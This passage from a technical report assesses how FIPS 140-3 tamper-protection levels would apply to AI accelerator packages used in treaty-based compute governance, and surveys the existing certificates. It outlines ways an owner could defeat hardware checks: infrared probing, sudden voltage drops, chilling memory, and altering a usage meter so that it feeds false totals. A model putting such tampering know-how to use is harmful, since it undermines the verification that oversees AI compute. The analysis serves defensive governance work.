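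FIPS 140-3 takes most of its requirements from ISO/IEC 19790:2012 and lets NIST adjust the details in separate publications (Federal Register, 2019). ISO/IEC published the third edition of that standard, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Security requirements for cryptographic modules*, in February 2025. But in May 2026 NIST still referred to the 2012 edition, and it doesn't appear to have announced a change since. A switch seems likely eventually, because the programme's staff helped to refine the new edition, according to *The Publication of ISO/IEC 19790:2025 and ISO/IEC 24759:2025* by the testing laboratory atsec. A package submitted in late 2026 would have to meet the 2012 requirements, while one planned for 2029 might have to meet the new ones.

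### One chip or several

AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), a primer on FIPS 140-3, lists three physical forms for a module. A single-chip module is one integrated circuit, as in a smart card. A multiple-chip embedded module is several connected chips inside a product that may have no physical protection of its own, such as an expansion card in a server. A multiple-chip standalone module is a complete device with a protected enclosure, such as an encrypting router.

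Under a literal reading of these definitions, a package with two compute dies and eight memory stacks is a multiple-chip embedded module. But the package is sold and soldered as one component, so its maker might argue that it counts as a single chip. The choice matters most at Level 4, where a multiple-chip module needs an envelope that detects intrusion and erases secrets. A single chip can instead have a hard, opaque coating that would probably wreck the chip if removed, and this needs no sensor or battery.

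An owner who can accept ruining most of the packages would still end up with a few exposed, working ones. A treaty that relied on Level 4 should therefore require the envelope for every form of package.

A maker can also certify only the root of trust. NIST's *Certificate #4810* covers an encryption block inside a larger Google chip, at Level 1 of the older standard, FIPS 140-2. Certifying one block is simpler than certifying a whole package, but on an accelerator it would leave the HBM, the interposer and the other dies outside the module. An owner could alter the usage meter that supplies the certified block's data without tampering with the block itself, and the block would then produce valid signatures for false totals.

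### Physical requirements of the four levels

The table summarises the main physical requirements of the 2012 edition. Each level adds to the one before.

| Level | Every form | Single chip | Multiple-chip embedded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts with standard passivation, a protective layer over the circuits | Nothing more | Production-grade enclosure, if there is one |
| 2 | Tamper evidence, and no direct view of the internals | Opaque, tamper-evident coating or enclosure | The same, or covers with seals or locks |
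| 3 | Protection against extreme voltage and temperature, or testing for them; erasure when someone opens a cover | Hard coating or strong enclosure | Hard resin or strong enclosure |
| 4 | Built-in protection against extreme voltage and temperature; protection against fault injection | Hard, removal-resistant coating or a detection envelope | Detection envelope with erasure |

FIPS 140-3 is somewhat stricter than its predecessor, FIPS 140-2. A table of the FIPS 140-2 requirements from the security-module maker Utimaco (2021) mentions extreme voltage and temperature only at Level 4, and doesn't mention fault injection under physical security. *FIPS 140-3*, by the certification consultancy Corsec, also notes that Level 3 now requires makers to number tamper-evident seals or make them identifiable in some other way, which would help a treaty inspector notice a replacement.

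An ordinary package, with a lid held on by adhesive, would compare as follows.

| Requirement | From level | Ordinary package | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production-grade parts | 1 | Meets it | None |
| Opaque to visible light | 2 | Meets it | None, but infrared light still gets through bare silicon |
| Tamper evidence | 2 | Could meet it | The cold plate hides the lid |
| Hard coating or strong enclosure | 3 | Could meet it with a stronger lid joint | Cooling and warpage |
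| Protection or testing for extreme voltage and temperature | 3 | Could meet it | Fast voltage changes |
| Fault-injection protection | 4 | Could meet it | Proof that it works on a large die |
| Detection envelope with erasure | 4 | Does not meet it | Cooling, external connections and battery size |

### Opacity, evidence and hardness

The opacity requirement applies to visible light (400 to 750 nanometres). Bare silicon blocks that range, so a lidless die could count as opaque and still be vulnerable to the infrared attacks described earlier. A governance standard would need to extend the range to at least 1,500 nanometres.

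Tamper evidence is easy to add to a package but hard to inspect. The cold plate covers the top, so an inspector would have to remove it to see a mark on the lid. On a lidless package, routine cooling repairs could damage a tamper-evident coating or provide an innocent explanation for damage caused by tampering.

The hardness requirement conflicts with cooling if the maker uses resin. A resin layer 100 micrometres thick with a conductivity of 1 W/m·K would make Rubin's compute dies about 144 °C hotter. A metal or ceramic plate soldered to the dies would add only a few degrees, and prying it off might well crack them. Such a plate could therefore satisfy Level 3, provided the package stayed flat enough.

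The material must also stay hard at high temperatures. A module's public security policy lists the temperatures at which the laboratory tested hardness, for example in Entrust's *nShield 5s Hardware Security Module FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2026). Resin softens as it warms, and an accelerator's edges may be far hotter than a sealed key-storage module's, so a moulding compound that passes at room temperature might fail at 95 °C.

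The rule about erasing secrets when someone opens a cover may not affect a permanently sealed package, because it has no cover to open. If the maker included a removable cold plate in the module, the plate would probably count as a cover, and every cooling repair that removed it would erase the keys.

### Voltage, temperature and erasure

At Level 3, the maker has two options. The module can monitor its own voltage and temperature and shut down or erase its secrets when either leaves the normal range. Alternatively, the laboratory can test whether extreme conditions, including temperatures from −100 to +200 °C, compromise the module. Level 4 allows only the first option.

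Accelerators already shut down when they overheat, so the main addition would be a minimum temperature limit, to stop an attacker from chilling the memory. The voltage requirement is less reassuring because laboratories change the voltage gradually, so they wouldn't reproduce the sudden drop that Mitard and colleagues used. Level 4 also requires fault-injection protection, which should cover such attacks, but the maker must document its methods and how it measures them, and there is no fixed pass mark for every product.

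The detection envelope is the hardest requirement to meet in a package, mainly because any mesh there presents cooling and wiring problems. The erasing circuit also has to stay active for as long as the module holds unprotected secrets. The H100's fuses hold such a secret even when the chip is stored without power, so the H100 would need a battery and a way to destroy the fuses' contents. Deriving the key from an enclosure PUF instead might remove the need for a battery, though NIST would have to accept that interpretation.

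### Certificates for accelerators and security processors

On 4 December 2026, NIST listed 771 active certificates. NVIDIA's H100 appears to be the only data-centre AI accelerator named in that list. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* gives its overall level as 2. Level 2 does not require a sensor or any response to tampering.

NIST's list doesn't give levels or boundaries, so most of the boundaries in this table are inferred from the modules' names. The level for AMD's laptop processors comes from atsec's *Cryptographic Testing*.

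| Module | Certificate | Level | Likely boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU | #5446, July 2026 | 2 | The GPU, but possibly its die, package or board |
| NVIDIA Vera PSC | #5600, November 2026 | Not listed | A security controller in the CPU that accompanies Rubin |
| AMD ASP, "Turin" | #5085, October 2025 | Not listed | The security coprocessor in a server CPU |
| AMD ASP, "Strix 1" and "Krackan 1" | #5237, April 2026 | 1 | The security coprocessor in two laptop processors |
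| Apple Secure Key Store | #5306, June 2026 | 2, apparently with physical security at 3 | The key store in Apple's processors |

The H100's boundary matters because a certificate for the whole board would show little about the strength of the package. A seal around the board could provide all the tamper evidence. In the AMD certificates, the module is only a coprocessor, and most of the surrounding chip is outside it. Apple's certificate is more encouraging because it suggests that a key store inside a large commercial processor can reach Level 3 for physical security.

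More such certificates may follow. On 28 November 2026, NIST's *IUT List* of modules still in testing included AMD's Versal, a family of programmable chips. Some Versal chips have HBM in the package. If the module covers one of these, its certificate could show how a laboratory treats memory beside a certified die.

### The few Level 4 products

Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the maximum rating (Level 4) in 2025, all from IBM or Private Machines and none of them an accelerator package. NIST's *Certificate #4558* and *Certificate #3164* describe IBM's 4770 and 4767, respectively, as multiple-chip embedded modules on PCIe cards. sec-certs' *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module* lists the 4769 at Level 4 as well. Private Machines' ENFORCER R1 is a standalone box. According to NIST's *Certificate #3932*, its enclosure erases the module's secrets immediately after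 physical tampering.

All FIPS 140-2 certificates were due to move to NIST's historical list by 21 September 2026, and the December list of active certificates contains no IBM coprocessor. This reflects the change of standard and doesn't mean that anyone has broken IBM's cards. Private Machines' newer ENFORCER R2 received certificate #5569 on 9 November. CyberSecTools' *Private Machines Inc*, a product directory and so a weak source, says the company designed the R2 for Level 4 and that it can run ordinary x86 software. If NIST certified it at that level, it would be the closest commercial precedent for an accelerator, because it puts general-purpose computing inside a tamper-responding boundary. However, that boundary is a whole enclosure, which has far more room for a mesh and a battery than a package does.

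### What a certificate leaves open

A Level 4 certificate doesn't show that a module could withstand a state laboratory. The standard covers commercial cryptography, which the Federal Register notice describes as protecting US information outside national security. Researchers broke an older IBM coprocessor, but Petrie and Aarne say that nobody has publicly broken the IBM and Private Machines devices now on sale. They consider the devices' strength against state-backed attackers unclear, partly because neither company publishes much about its defences.

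The certificates for IBM's 4767 and 4770 also list "Mitigation of Other Attacks" as not applicable. Under FIPS 140-2, that area covered attacks such as power analysis and fault injection, so the overall Level 4 rating doesn't cover them. FIPS 140-3 has a separate area for attacks that don't touch the components, but the international standard leaves the test thresholds to the certifying authority.

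The certificate does not cover memory outside the module, and it covers memory inside less fully than a buyer might expect. The standard's erasure rules apply to sensitive security parameters, mainly keys and passwords, and treat model weights as ordinary data. A package could therefore erase its keys, leave the weights readable in HBM and still pass validation.

The laboratory does not check whether a usage meter counts correctly or a licence rule has loopholes, except where these use cryptographic functions that the standard covers. Updates are also a problem because each certificate applies to specific hardware and firmware versions. According to sec-certs' record for the IBM 4769, a card with other components installed no longer runs as a validated module. A governance scheme that changed its rules every few months would need to keep the rule logic separate from the certified firmware,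 or recertify the firmware each time.

Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, comes closer than FIPS 140-3 to measuring how hard an attack would be. Its evaluators try to break the product and give each successful attack points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, samples and equipment it took. For smart cards, they score developing an attack separately from repeating it, and a chip earns the top rating only if every attack they find scores at least 31 points. Separate scores would suit governance, because a state might spend a year developing an attack that then takes a day per accelerator. But attacks that score 31 or more can still break a chip with the top rating, and a state laboratory could carry out many of those. The points for samples would also need rethinking, since an owner of 16,000 accelerators can easily spare a hundred. No data-centre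 accelerator seems to have such a rating yet.
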